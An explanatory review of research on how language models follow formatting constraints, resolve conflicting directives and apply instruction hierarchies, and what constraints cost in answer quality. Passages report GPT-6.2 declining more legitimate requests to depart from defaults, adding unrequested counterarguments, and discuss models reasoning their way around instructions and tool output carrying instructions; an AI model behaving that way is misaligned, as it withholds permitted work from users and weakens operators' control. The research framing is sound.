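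Long lists with conditions are common in instructions for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. The instructions in *AGENTIF* (2025) average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints, and models rarely follow the longest ones perfectly. The paper suggests splitting such tasks into smaller ones. This might help because, under Vasileva's formula, a constraint in a set of four had a success rate of about 56%, compared with 29% in a set of twelve. But splitting works only if the constraints belong to separate steps. A word limit on the final text, for example, still applies after every step that changes the text.

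### Does reasoning before the answer help?

Drafting and counting before the reply partly helped with short word targets, and should also help with other constraints on the whole text. But reasoning uses up output tokens, and may lead the model to focus on the problem and neglect the form of the answer.

In Vasileva's experiments, telling three models to plan before writing made no consistent difference, but a larger output allowance helped. With the larger allowance and no planning instruction, DeepSeek V4 Pro met all its constraints at once more than 50% of the time for up to four constraints, instead of two. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when its allowance increased from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. The other models kept the smaller allowance, so the ranking may underrate those that reason at length.

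*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) summarises two 2025 studies that found signs that reasoning harms instruction following. In MathIF, compliance got worse as models became better at mathematical reasoning. ReasonIF tests directives about the reasoning itself, such as which language to reason in. Open reasoning models followed these in fewer than 25% of cases, and less often on harder problems. But a low ReasonIF score doesn't show that reasoning makes models worse at following directives about the answer, because a model can fail to follow a directive about its reasoning and still follow one about its answer.

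Yakovleva and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to do better on ReasonIF. A program or another model, called the editor, finds the first place where the reasoning breaks the directive and replaces as little text as possible, on average fewer than two tokens. For example, if the model should reason in Chinese but begins in English, the editor supplies a Chinese opening. The model continues from there until the next violation. Training then raises the probability of only the corrections, which come from a fixed set of outputs in the offline version and from the model's current outputs in the online version.

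| Training of Qwen3-32B | ReasonIF | Directives not in training | Accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 13% | 2% | 61% |
| SFT on whole corrected outputs | 40% | 5% | 61% |
| SFT-GPT | 92% | 63% | 43% |
| GRPO | 64% | 30% | 60% |
| Corrections only, offline | 87% | 68% | 57% |
| Corrections only, online | 97% | 34% | 59% |

The second and fifth rows use the same outputs but differ in which tokens count towards the loss. Compliance with new directives rose by 3 points when the loss covered whole outputs and by 66 when it covered only the corrections. This strongly supports the idea that ordinary SFT dilutes the signal from the few tokens where a directive matters. SFT-GPT, which judging by its label apparently used examples written by a GPT model, also generalised well to new directives, but it lowered the model's score on hard maths by 18 points. Online training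 did best on familiar directives but much worse than offline training on new ones, so training a model closely on its own mistakes doesn't guarantee that it will generalise better.

Models don't seem bound to neglect directives when they reason at length, since training removed most of the neglect for the directives it covered. To measure how reasoning affects the final answer, researchers would have to run the same model with and without reasoning, on the same constraints and with enough room for output in both cases.

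### Changing what the model would have done anyway

In *ReFormBench*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) compare each model's answers with its default style. They first collect the model's answer to a question with no directive on format. If that answer contains a bullet list, the directive "no bullet lists" requires a change, which they call a correction. If it doesn't, the model's default style already satisfies the directive. Each instruction is a separate prompt, so a correction doesn't mean repairing an earlier answer in a conversation.

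This test resembles the changed-directive test, but it also checks whether a change holds when the same directive appears alongside different ones. One prompt might combine "no bullet lists" with a required heading, and another might combine it with a fixed ending. The model has to avoid bullets in both. The test has 5,000 instructions with three constraints each, based on 910 questions.

Kimi K3 did best of the ten models. It made a single change everywhere the test called for it 80.2% of the time, two changes 63.9% of the time and three 50.0% of the time. If its success at each change didn't depend on the others, the rates for two and three would be 64% and 52%, very close to those reported. The match is only suggestive, because the three figures cover different sets of directives, and because Gao and colleagues multiplied estimated probabilities wherever the two judge models disagreed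 and no person had reviewed the case.

The ranking of models also depends on the measure. DeepSeek V4 Pro met all three constraints slightly more often than Qwen3.6-27B (66.4% against 65.5%), but Qwen was better at departing from its own default (47.8% against 44.8% on the combined score for one, two and three changes). Some of DeepSeek's compliance must therefore have come from directives that matched its usual style. All these scores are lower than a user would see on typical requests, because Gao and colleagues discarded the instructions that were easiest for the ten models.

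### Keeping a directive over several turns

A user who writes "Answer in three bullets from now on" expects the directive to hold for later questions. The directive is still in the model's input at the tenth turn, but each turn has added text between it and the answer. A model with an independent 95% chance of following the directive at each turn would follow it in all ten turns about 60% of the time.

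In a long conversation, earlier answers probably influence later ones because they stay in the input and act as examples. Several answers in three bullets make another likely, and one lapse may lead to more. This also makes it hard to use SFT to teach a model to keep following a directive, because the model can predict the next answer's format from the earlier answers without using the directive. A conversation in which the user makes an exception ("Explain this one in a paragraph") and then returns to other questions would teach more, because copying the format of the most recent answer would then be a mistake.

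Revising an answer also tests persistence, since the model has to fix one fault while still following the other instructions. When Vasileva gave three models their own answers to check and revise, the share of prompts with every constraint met rose by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not rise for Claude 4.7 Opus. The test covered only one round of revision, and no new request came between the directive and the revision.

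There is less evidence for newer models. In TechRadar's *OpenAI says GPT-6.2 is better at following complicated instructions in ChatGPT* (2026), a journalist asked for five weekday dinners under $65, each ready in under 30 minutes, with no dairy or seafood and with leftovers from Monday to use on Wednesday. When he then asked for Wednesday's dinner to be portable and cold, without repeating the other conditions, GPT-6.2 still followed them. It also kept a 15-minute buffer when he moved an appointment in a day's schedule. He acknowledges that two successes prove little. He didn't run GPT-6 on the same tasks, and one change of plan doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 would still follow the original conditions after twenty.

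### OpenAI's figures for GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT's ordinary chat on 23 November 2026. Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化* (2026) reports an internal OpenAI result of 78.1% on complex instructions, up from 62.5% for GPT-6. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT just got a major GPT-6.2 upgrade* (2026) gives the same figures, from OpenAI's internal testing on particularly challenging instructions.

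The press accounts omit the number of prompts, the kinds of instruction they contained, whether a program or a judge model scored the answers, and whether an answer had to meet every condition to pass. This makes the improvement hard to interpret. If each prompt had five independent constraints and an answer had to meet all of them, the success rate per constraint would have risen from 91% to 95%. If each prompt had only one constraint, that rate would have risen by the full 15.6 points. The figures also can't be compared with IFBench or Vasileva's results, because the prompts differ.

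According to Clubic's *ChatGPT passe à GPT-6.2* (2026), GPT-6.2 follows directives for rewriting text and editing code better than its predecessor, but in OpenAI's evaluation the success rate on legitimate requests to depart from the company's default rules of behaviour fell from 60.6% to 48.6%. For example, when a user asks it to argue one side of a controversial question, the new model is more likely to add the other side's arguments.

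## What does a model do when instructions conflict?

If a user asks for "exactly three bullets" and later in the same message writes "no bullets", no answer can satisfy both. The model has to drop one directive, look for a compromise or ask what the user meant. Ordinary instruction–response pairs teach it almost nothing about which to choose.

### Why ordinary pairs don't teach a choice

Developers try to keep conflicts out of their training data. Dong and colleagues, Ye and colleagues, and Pyatkin and colleagues all screened their prompts for conflicting directives. This makes sense if the aim is compliance, because no response to a contradictory prompt can pass every check. But it means the model gets no training in choosing between directives that conflict.

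Imagine one model that always puts the system message first, and another that always obeys whichever directive comes last. If every directive in the dataset is compatible with the others, both models can write the same responses and have the same loss, so training has no reason to favour either. In the notation used earlier, with B for the form of the response, D for the directives and R for who gave each one,

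I(B; R | D) = 0.

Once the model has read the directives, knowing who gave them doesn't help it predict the response.

A few accidental conflicts in the data wouldn't fix this. Suppose 100 pairs contain a contradiction, and the people who wrote the responses followed the later directive in 70 of them for no consistent reason. The model would minimize its loss, at 0.61 nats per conflict, by copying the 70–30 split. It would then follow the later directive about 70% of the time because the writers happened to, though nobody chose that as a rule.

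### Two directives in one message

In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested what models do when a single user's instructions contradict each other. They started with 100 requests for emails, plans, stories, reviews, articles and answers to questions. GPT-4o added constraints to each request, then wrote new constraints that contradicted them. Annotators corrected the results and revised any doubtful conflicts, such as "150–200 words" against "must be brief". In one prompt, an email has to contain exactly five sentences and also at least ten. It also has to open both with "I hope this message finds you well" and with an apology. GPT-4o simply wrote an email. Claude 3.5 Sonnet pointed out both contradictions and asked which version the user wanted.

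The team first asked models directly whether an instruction contained a conflict. For most kinds of conflict, they used 100 instructions with one contradiction and 100 without any. The score was

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

DeepSeek-R1 averaged 91.5%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3% and GPT-4o 84.9%. He and colleagues compare these scores with random guessing, which gets about 50%, but a model that always answers "yes" would get 66.7% on a balanced set. Gemini 1.5 Flash (67.1%) and Llama 3.1 8B (65.9%) scored about the same as that, so there is little evidence that they could tell contradictory instructions from coherent ones.

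The scores also let us roughly estimate the number of false alarms. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored exactly 88.5% on five of the nine kinds of conflict. A model gets that score if it finds all 100 conflicts but also reports a conflict in 26 of the 100 coherent instructions, and the other four scores fit the same 26 false alarms. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet seems to have raised only about nine false alarms, but it missed roughly half of the conflicts between a required keyword and a required phrase.

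Next, the team gave models the contradictory instructions as ordinary requests, without mentioning conflicts. With one or two conflicts in the prompt, GPT-4o answered without mentioning a conflict 97.5% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, but it told the user about the conflict in only 45% of cases. In 36% it asked for clarification, and in 9% it named the conflict, chose a resolution and answered. Claude models were more likely to mention a conflict when the prompt contained more of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 32% of cases with one or two conflicts and in 64% with five or six.

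He et al. conclude that models recognise conflicts but fail to report them. The claim that models recognise conflicts goes slightly beyond the evidence, because a model that can identify a contradiction when asked about it may still not have detected it while writing an email. Either way, the user gets an answer that breaks one of the directives, with no warning.

The researchers put a prompt before each request that told the model to check for contradictions and ask about any it found. This helped, but it had a drawback.

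| Model | Asked about a real conflict, no extra prompt | Asked about a real conflict, with extra prompt | Asked when there was no conflict, with extra prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 84% | 22% |

The importance of the last column depends on how common contradictions are. If 5% of requests contained one, GPT-4o with the extra prompt would ask a justified question in about 4.8% of requests and an unnecessary one in 38%, so only about one question in nine would be justified. Training could presumably do better than a prompt, but the data would need to include contradictory requests followed by a question and similar but coherent requests answered directly.

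When models did pick a directive silently, they tended to pick the later one. For three kinds of conflict, the team placed the new constraint either before or after the original, and models were more likely to follow each constraint when it came second. Only the order changed, so a preference for one of the constraints can't explain the shift. Obeying the later directive is often sensible because people add corrections at the end, but it works badly for someone who has pasted together two sets of requirements without knowing that they conflict.

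### The system message against the user

In a chat product, conflicting directives often come from different people. A company's system message may limit replies to a few sentences, while a user asks for a long explanation. The usual solution is an instruction hierarchy, in which the system message takes priority over the user's message. But the system message comes first in the sequence, so a model that tended to follow the later directive would follow the user's instead.

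In *Control Illusion* (2025), Geng, Li and colleagues gave six models conflicting constraints on form, such as "at least 10 sentences" in the system message and "fewer than 5" from the user. No answer can meet both constraints, and a program can check which one was met. The models did not reliably follow the system message over the user's. They often favoured one kind of constraint regardless of which message it came from. A model that tends to write short answers will appear to put the system message first whenever that message asks for the shorter answer, so a fair test has to run each conflict again with the constraints swapped.

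Geng and colleagues also found that other signs of authority, such as presenting a directive as the view of an expert or a majority, influenced models more than the labels "system" and "user". This fits the earlier discussion of pretraining, because pretraining data includes many texts in which people defer to experts, whereas the role markers of a chat template appear mostly in later training.

*IHEval* (2025) covers a wider range of tasks, with versions where the sources agree and versions where they conflict. All the models tested did much worse when they conflicted, and the best open model resolved only 48% of conflicts correctly. These results are from early 2025, and later models have had more training on precedence.

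### How hierarchy training builds its examples

A rule of precedence sounds simple, but it doesn't mean ignoring everyone except the highest source. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, use the order system, user, conversation history, tool output, and define the instructions that apply as

active instructions = all instructions − those that conflict with one from a higher source.

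If the system message says "at most five sentences" and the user asks for an answer in French, the model should follow both and write up to five sentences in French. If the user asks for ten sentences in French, the model should disregard only the requested length and still answer in French, in at most five sentences.

The model also has to determine which text counts as an instruction. In one of their examples, a tool returns an email in which someone asks when a company's next model will come out. If the user wants a summary of new emails, the model should treat the question as content to report. If the user wants replies to new emails, the model should respond to the question, subject to any limits in the system message.

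Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI built training data for such a hierarchy in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). For examples without a conflict, they split a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across messages of different rank. The target was the response to the whole request, so the model learned to keep following lower-ranked instructions that fit with the higher ones. In the other examples, a lower-ranked instruction contradicted a higher one, and the target was the response the model would have given without seeing the lower one. They trained GPT-3.5 on both kinds, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

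Training needs both examples where the system and user directives conflict and examples where they are compatible. A model trained only on conflicts could reach a low loss by ignoring the user's directives whenever there is a system message. Training only on compatible examples, like ordinary instruction tuning, would not teach the model which directive to follow when they conflict.

If the system message always sets the lower sentence limit in the training conflicts, a model that has learned "the lower limit wins" has the same loss as one that has learned "the system message wins". If half the examples swap the two limits between the sources, a model that ignores the source has an average loss of at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats, per conflict. "Obey the first message" and "obey the system message" also give the same result on these examples. Adding conversations in which a user changes their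 mind, and the later message should win, would separate those two rules.

Researchers have tried other ways to make models take an instruction's source into account. Wu and colleagues changed the model itself, adding information to each token about the kind of message it came from. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* that IH-Challenge, a large training set from Guo and colleagues (2026), keeps its underlying tasks easy. This makes it more likely that a failure comes from choosing the wrong instruction rather than from being unable to do the task. That is useful for reinforcement learning, because the reward then depends mostly on whether the model followed the instruction that takes precedence.

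### Where reasoning models still fail

A model that breaks the hierarchy may have overlooked the system message, ranked the instructions wrongly, or got both right and then written the wrong thing. Kariyappa and Suh call these identification, resolution and realisation failures. They used the written reasoning of three recent models, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to find where each failed answer first went wrong. In a realisation failure, for example, the reasoning correctly concludes that the answer must be in lower case, but the answer opens with a capital letter.

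The tests of conflicts over form used 541 IHEval examples about features such as capital letters, quotation marks, bullet counts and word counts. Zero, four or eight ordinary exchanges separated the system message from the user message that contradicted it. Models generally broke the hierarchy more often as the number of exchanges grew. When Qwen failed with no exchanges in between, its reasoning usually mentioned both instructions but ranked them wrongly. With more exchanges, its reasoning increasingly left out the system's directive. Gemma's failures shifted in the same direction, although Gemma failed much less often.

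So hierarchy training on short examples may not fix the way a long conversation weakens a directive, because the model can't apply a precedence rule to an instruction it has overlooked. This diagnosis relies on another model's reading of the reasoning, though, and written reasoning isn't a complete record of what a model computes, as Kariyappa and Suh acknowledge.

Their clearest result comes from a smaller experiment, in which the system message told Gemma to answer only in English and the last user message asked for a reply in French. Gemma kept to English 61.7% of the time when there was one exchange between the two messages, and never when there were eight. Yet when the researchers showed Gemma the same conversation and asked whether the last request conflicted with an earlier instruction, it was right nearly every time, and it was equally good at recognising that a French answer broke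 the rule. ConInstruct found the same gap between detecting a conflict and acting on it in older models given a single message.

Kariyappa and Suh used this gap to correct the errors without further training. In one method, a second copy of the model reads the conversation while the first answers. If it finds a conflict, the system throws away the unfinished answer, inserts a warning and starts again. In the other, the model drafts an answer, checks it against the higher-ranked instructions and rewrites it if necessary. The second method can also catch realisation failures, but it adds a step to every request. Across Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3, the better method removed 81% to 99% of the failures on conflicts over form. This is strong evidence that the models could apply the hierarchy but often didn't in an ordinary run.

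### More than two ranks

Besides a system message and a user's request, a coding agent may receive instructions from a company style guide, a project file and tool descriptions, all with different levels of authority. Zhang, Li and colleagues therefore attached a rank to each instruction in the prompt. A model might see "use tabs" with rank 7 and "use two spaces" with rank 3, along with a rule that the lower number wins. The ranks were random and unrelated to position, so the model had to read the numbers.

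The 853 tasks have up to 12 ranks. In the coding half, each prompt contains 12 directives on style, and the model should follow six of them and write code that works. The other half uses long instructions for agents, with an average of 12.8 directives to follow and 6.6 to ignore. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 42.7% of the tasks, the most of the 13 models. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 33.2%.

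These totals make ranking look harder than it is. A task counts as passed only if the model follows every winning directive, so a model that followed each of 13 independent directives 93% of the time would pass only about 39% of tasks, even if it never confused two ranks. OpenAI reported a rate above 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two ranks. Zhang and colleagues compare GPT-5.4's score with that rate, but OpenAI's tests used different tasks, such as protecting the system message from extraction.

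A further experiment isolates the effect better by keeping the number of winning style directives fixed and adding losing ones. The prompts went from six ranks with no conflicts to 12 ranks with up to 11 conflicts. Scores fell for every model, with drops ranging from 6.8 points for Qwen3.5-9B to 24.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The longer prompts might account for a little of that, but most of the added text was directives the model was supposed to rule out, which is the skill being tested.

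Reasoning helped a great deal. GPT-5.4 passed 15.5% of the coding tasks with no reasoning and 60.9% with the most. The two Claude models did worse with a little reasoning than with none, because with reasoning switched off they worked through the conflicts in the visible answer before writing the code. Models that reasoned more than others did not reliably do better. Qwen3.5-397B typically used about seven times as many reasoning tokens as GPT-5.4, spending much of its reasoning on rechecking drafts, and came ninth on coding.

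The models evidently used the priority numbers, but they also responded to details that don't affect the order and so should make no difference. When ranks such as 1, 2 and 3 were replaced with scores such as 91 and 55, where the higher number wins, GPT-5.4 lost 8.4 points on coding and Opus 4.6 lost 8.0. Shifting the scores by up to three points, without changing their order, changed GPT-5.4's result between pass and fail on 16.4% of tasks. Some of those changes may be due to chance, and running the unchanged prompts twice would show how many.

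### A directive against a trained habit

A directive sometimes conflicts with a habit from training rather than with another instruction. For example, a request for code without comments contradicts nothing else in the prompt, but most of the code in the model's fine-tuning data probably had comments, because people who write example responses try to write good ones.

*Inverse IFEval* (2025) collects requests for things that the people who build fine-tuning data normally avoid, such as code without comments, text with deliberate flaws, and answers based on a counterfactual premise. It has 1,012 questions in Chinese and English across 23 subjects, and a judge model scores the answers. IFEval would reward many of a model's habits, such as tidy layouts and complete answers, because they break few constraints, but the same habits cause failures on Inverse IFEval.

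A calculation with invented numbers shows why a strong habit is hard to override. Suppose a directive multiplies the odds of the requested form by 50. If the model would use that form half the time without the directive, the rate rises to 98%, but if it would use the form only 1% of the time, the rate rises to just 34%. Instruction tuning on uniformly well-made responses lowers that starting rate, so it can make the model less likely to follow directives that never appear in the training data.

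The inoculation experiments suggest a remedy, which is to mix training pairs in which the user asks for uncommented code and gets it with otherwise similar pairs in which the code has comments. ReFormBench measures how well models depart from their own default layout, and Inverse IFEval also tests requests that look like mistakes. For example, a model trained to help may correct the spelling in a text that was supposed to have errors.

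Developers' rules mostly give a user's directive priority over the model's defaults. OpenAI lets an explicit request from the user override some defaults, and a hint is enough to override the weakest ones. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) gives objectivity as an example. A user can ask the model to argue from a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't do so just because it guesses the user would like to hear it.

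### What the words say and what they are for

A directive can also conflict with the user's reason for giving it. A user may ask for a three-bullet summary of an article that makes only two points. A third bullet would add nothing, so two would probably serve the user better, even though they would violate the directive and fail any check for compliance with it.

OpenAI sets out its answer in the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which predates the latest revision, explains that every rule and instruction has a level of authority, and that the model should give priority to both the letter and the spirit of instructions from higher levels. So a user shouldn't be able to get round a developer's rule by finding a gap in its wording.

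The revision of 29 October 2026 gives more weight to the purpose behind instructions. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't cover. It names faithfulness to human intent as the first of five values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that this means working out what users, developers and OpenAI want rather than simply following their words.

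OpenAI also puts a limit on this. In a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his review of the new text, OpenAI warns that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" would put its own judgement in place of the user's. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat that guess as the user's decision. Similarly, in an example about job offers described in Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the model may use priorities that a person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, provided that it shows these assumptions and lets the person correct them.

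When a user contradicts their own earlier directive, both instructions have the same level of authority, so under the rules the later one takes precedence. Models in ConInstruct also tended to follow the later instruction. But Mowshowitz describes a case in which the purpose of the earlier directive matters. A user has told the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and then asks for a lava cake. The model should place the order if the user says they know about the earlier request, but check first if they don't mention it. Mowshowitz thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly. He also complains more broadly that many of the new examples have an obvious answer and so give little guidance for hard cases.

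Anthropic takes a similar position in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, which warns against reading a request too literally or too freely. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want a different argument. In one example of a conflict over form, an operator (the company that runs the product) has told Claude to reply only in formal English, and a user writes in French. The operator may have cared about formality and never thought of French speakers, or may have wanted English regardless of the user's language. If the rest of the system message doesn't settle the matter, Claude can answer formally in both English and French.

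That answer would clearly fail Kariyappa and Suh's English-only test, which has one correct response and doesn't allow for a guess about the operator's reasons. Tests of precedence that are scored by simple programs measure whether a model followed the instruction literally, so a model that tried to serve the instruction's purpose could score lower.

Literal compliance has advantages, though. A user can predict what a literal model will do and then check whether it did. If other software reads the output, even a helpful extra sentence can make the response useless. A model that departs from the wording to serve the user's purpose may also guess that purpose wrong, and an unexplained departure looks the same as a failure to follow the instruction. But users leave a lot unsaid. A user who asks for a summary of "at most 50 words" doesn't want a single word, and few people list the obvious exceptions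 to a rule. A strictly literal model would therefore need much longer instructions, and longer lists of instructions cause other failures.

Which of these matters more depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose the model thinks that following the words would defeat their purpose, and is right with probability p. Departing from the words is worthwhile if

p > cost of a wrong departure / (cost of a wrong departure + cost of wrong literal compliance).

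If a web form rejects anything over 50 words, exceeding the limit by mistake might be nine times as bad as leaving out a useful detail, so the model would need to be more than 90% sure that exceeding it is right. If writing two bullets instead of three would only briefly surprise the user, being slightly more than 50% sure might be enough. A wrong departure does less harm if the model explains it ("The article makes only two points, so there are two bullets"), because the user can then ask for the third. For most directives on form, then, a model should follow the literal wording unless it has good evidence that the user wants something else, and it should say so when it departs from the wording.

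Training a model to follow the spirit of an instruction is harder than training it to count bullets. A checking program gives full marks to an answer with an empty third bullet and none to one with two bullets and an explanation, so RLVR on verifiable constraints pushes models towards following the letter. CNA reports that current models don't fully reflect the revised Spec and that OpenAI is exploring new training methods for it. Mowshowitz, writing about an earlier edition in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, accepted that models have to follow the spirit of a rule for the system to work well, but worried about where that leads as they become more capable. A model with more freedom to interpret its instructions can also reason its way around them more easily.

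## Can a model obey a directive and still answer well?

A model can meet every constraint in a prompt and still answer much worse than it would have without them. The clearest evidence comes from directives that should barely affect the quality of the answer. A good writer can explain photosynthesis without commas, but when researchers banned commas, several instruction-tuned models left out much of the explanation.

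### Banning a comma

Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, wrote 40 prompts that call for an answer of several paragraphs, such as "Explain gradient descent in simple terms." They added one of eight directives to each. Six of the directives each banned one feature: commas, colons, semicolons, lists, the word "the", or a set of five linking words such as "however". Of the other two, one banned commas and colons, and the other banned commas and lists. None of the directives limited the answer's length or content.

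GPT-4o, acting as judge, compared the answers with and without the directive side by side, in random order. It rated each answer from 1 to 10 for how thoroughly it covered the topic. GPT-4o made 320 such comparisons for each model.

| Model | Change in comprehensiveness | Comparisons won by the unconstrained answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | −17.4% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | −25.9% | 97.5% |
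| GPT-4o mini | −31.0% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | −34.7% | 99.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | −37.7% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | −37.9% | 99.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | −48.1% | 99.7% |

The paper reports losses of 14–48%. The lower figure is Mistral's 14.2% loss, measured with a different judge, GPT-4o mini.

Llama 3.1 8B obeyed the directives 93.7% of the time on average and Qwen2.5 7B 95.6%, so both would have scored high on a test like IFEval. The main exception was the ban on colons, which Llama followed only 65.8% of the time because it kept writing headings such as "Step 1:".

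The answers also became much shorter. Without commas, Llama's answers fell from an average of 685 tokens to 297. Qwen normally explained vaccines in 402 words and seven numbered steps, but without the word "the" it wrote a single paragraph of 55 words.

Because a short answer can still be good, the team also had ten people with graduate-level education in science or technology compare 960 pairs of answers from three models. The raters did not know about the directives. Their ratings of comprehensiveness fell by 17.4% for Mistral, 27.0% for Llama and 46.9% for Qwen, close to the falls in the judge models' ratings. Their ratings of correctness fell less, by 6% to 22%.

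Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues report that ratings of information fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as ratings of concision and readability, and conclude that the answers lost real content. They leave correctness out of their average for information, although they list it among the information criteria. Including correctness lowers the range to about 1.3 to 2.0, which still supports their conclusion.

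They also had GPT-4o list the factual claims in unconstrained answers to eight of the prompts and look for each claim in the constrained answers. Only 49.8% of the claims appeared there. This probably overstates the loss, because a second unconstrained answer would also omit some of the claims. When Mistral had to write without lists, GPT-4o rated its answers just 2.8% less comprehensive, yet they contained only 59% of the original claims. The human ratings are better evidence of how much the answers lost.

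Directives that companies use had similar effects. When the prompt banned openers such as "Certainly!", Qwen's answers shrank from 448 words to 113 and lost 40.4% of their comprehensiveness, while Llama's lost 17.6%. Asking for a formal tone reduced comprehensiveness by 20.2% for Qwen and 12.6% for Llama. Asking for plain language reduced it more, but a ban on jargon is supposed to remove some detail.

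### Is the loss a failure of planning?

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues argue that the models can write a full answer under these constraints but settle on a short one before they start. They had three models answer ten prompts freely and then rewrite the answers without commas or without "the". Llama's rewritten answers kept 96% of the original length, compared with 49% when it followed the directive from the start. Mistral's figures were 91% and 52%, and Qwen's were 59% and 13%. Qwen kept only 40% when rewriting without commas, so that constraint may be difficult for it in itself.

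This is good evidence that the models can write longer answers that obey the directive. It is weaker evidence about planning, because the rewriting prompt also told the model to stay comprehensive and the original prompt didn't. A fair control would add the same request to the original prompt. A model might also take a ban on commas or friendly openers as a hint that the user wants something short and simple. It would then be misjudging the user, which is a different fault from being unable to plan.

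The team's second argument uses linear probes on the hidden state of the prompt's last token. In five tuned models, the best probes predicted the length of the coming answer with an R² between 0.51 and 0.94, where

R² = 1 − (the probe's squared error / the squared error of always guessing the average length).

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average length scores 0. Two-thirds of the prompts contained a ban, and the bans made answers much shorter. As in RealControlBench, a probe could score well just by detecting the extra words in the prompt. Such a probe would do best in the models whose answers shrink most, which is the pattern the team found and took as support for its account. In Qwen, a probe on the earliest layer already reached 0.77. Predicting length only for prompts with a ban would be a better test.

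Their last argument concerns base models. Averaged over the eight directives, the base version of Qwen2.5 7B improved by 7%, while Llama's lost 8% and Mistral's lost 11%. The team concludes that instruction tuning ties a model's competence to a narrow set of surface forms. The average for Llama hides a lot of variation, however:

| Directive | Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | Llama 3.1 8B, base |
|---|---|---|
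| No "the" | −24.2% | −23% |
| No semicolons | −25.6% | −20% |
| No commas | −31.0% | −18% |
| No commas or colons | −31.7% | −14% |
| No colons | −28.3% | −9% |
| No linking words | −22.5% | −3% |
| No lists | −16.8% | +12% |
| No commas or lists | −26.6% | +17% |

The base model's answers got worse under six of the eight directives, and banning "the" hurt them about as much as it hurt the tuned model's. The base model's average decline looks small mainly because banning lists improved its answers. The team suggests that base models often write repetitive, poorly organised text and that banning lists pushes them towards more focused prose.

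Base models' scores also had less room to fall, since their unconstrained answers scored around 6 out of 10, while the tuned models' scored between 8 and 9. The base models may also have obeyed directives less often, and ignoring a directive wouldn't lower their scores. We can't check this because the published compliance rates cover only two tuned models. The base models' probes had negative R² values, but the team fitted them to 30 samples instead of 120, so a poor fit is unsurprising.

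The experiments capped every answer at 1,024 tokens. For tuned models, this should make the loss look smaller, because the cap cuts off long unconstrained answers more often than short constrained ones. For base models, which often keep writing until something stops them, the cap could hide a difference.

Tuning seems to make the loss larger and more consistent. In Qwen, a 7% gain became a 48% loss, while in Mistral the loss grew only from 11% to 17%. Four of the seven tuned models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and none is a leading model of 2026. Greater size alone didn't prevent the loss in the older models, since Llama 3.3 70B lost more than Llama 3.1 8B.

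### What strict formats cost

Software that reads a model's output often needs it in JSON or another strict format. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measured what this costs as

format tax = accuracy with no format requested − accuracy in the requested format.

One study tested ten models on maths, science and logic problems, asking for answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. For the six open-weight models, merely asking for a format lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points on average.

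Developers can also force compliance with constrained decoding, in which software blocks every token that would break the format. This raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell slightly, from 57.3% to 55.7%. When the model could answer in any form, its accuracy was 61.5%.

Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost no accuracy on average when the prompt asked for a format. Constrained decoding, in which software forces the output to fit a format, was still risky outside JSON. With XML, it lowered GPT-5.4 nano's maths accuracy by 59 points, because the model filled the answer field with phrases like "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

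Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, got a very different result for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose accuracy on hard maths problems fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when it had to answer in JSON. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 89%. Lee and colleagues' format had one field for reasoning and one for the answer, while Fan's had fields for the problem, the known values, the approach and a list of verified steps. Haiku often ran out of tokens before finishing Fan's format. When Fan asked it for the same details in ordinary prose, it scored 80.7%.

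GPT-4o mini's accuracy varied widely with the output format. It solved 60% of the problems in free text, 51% when it only had to produce valid JSON, and 34% with Fan's long list of fields. When it had to submit its answer through a function call, it usually wrote no reasoning first and solved 10%.

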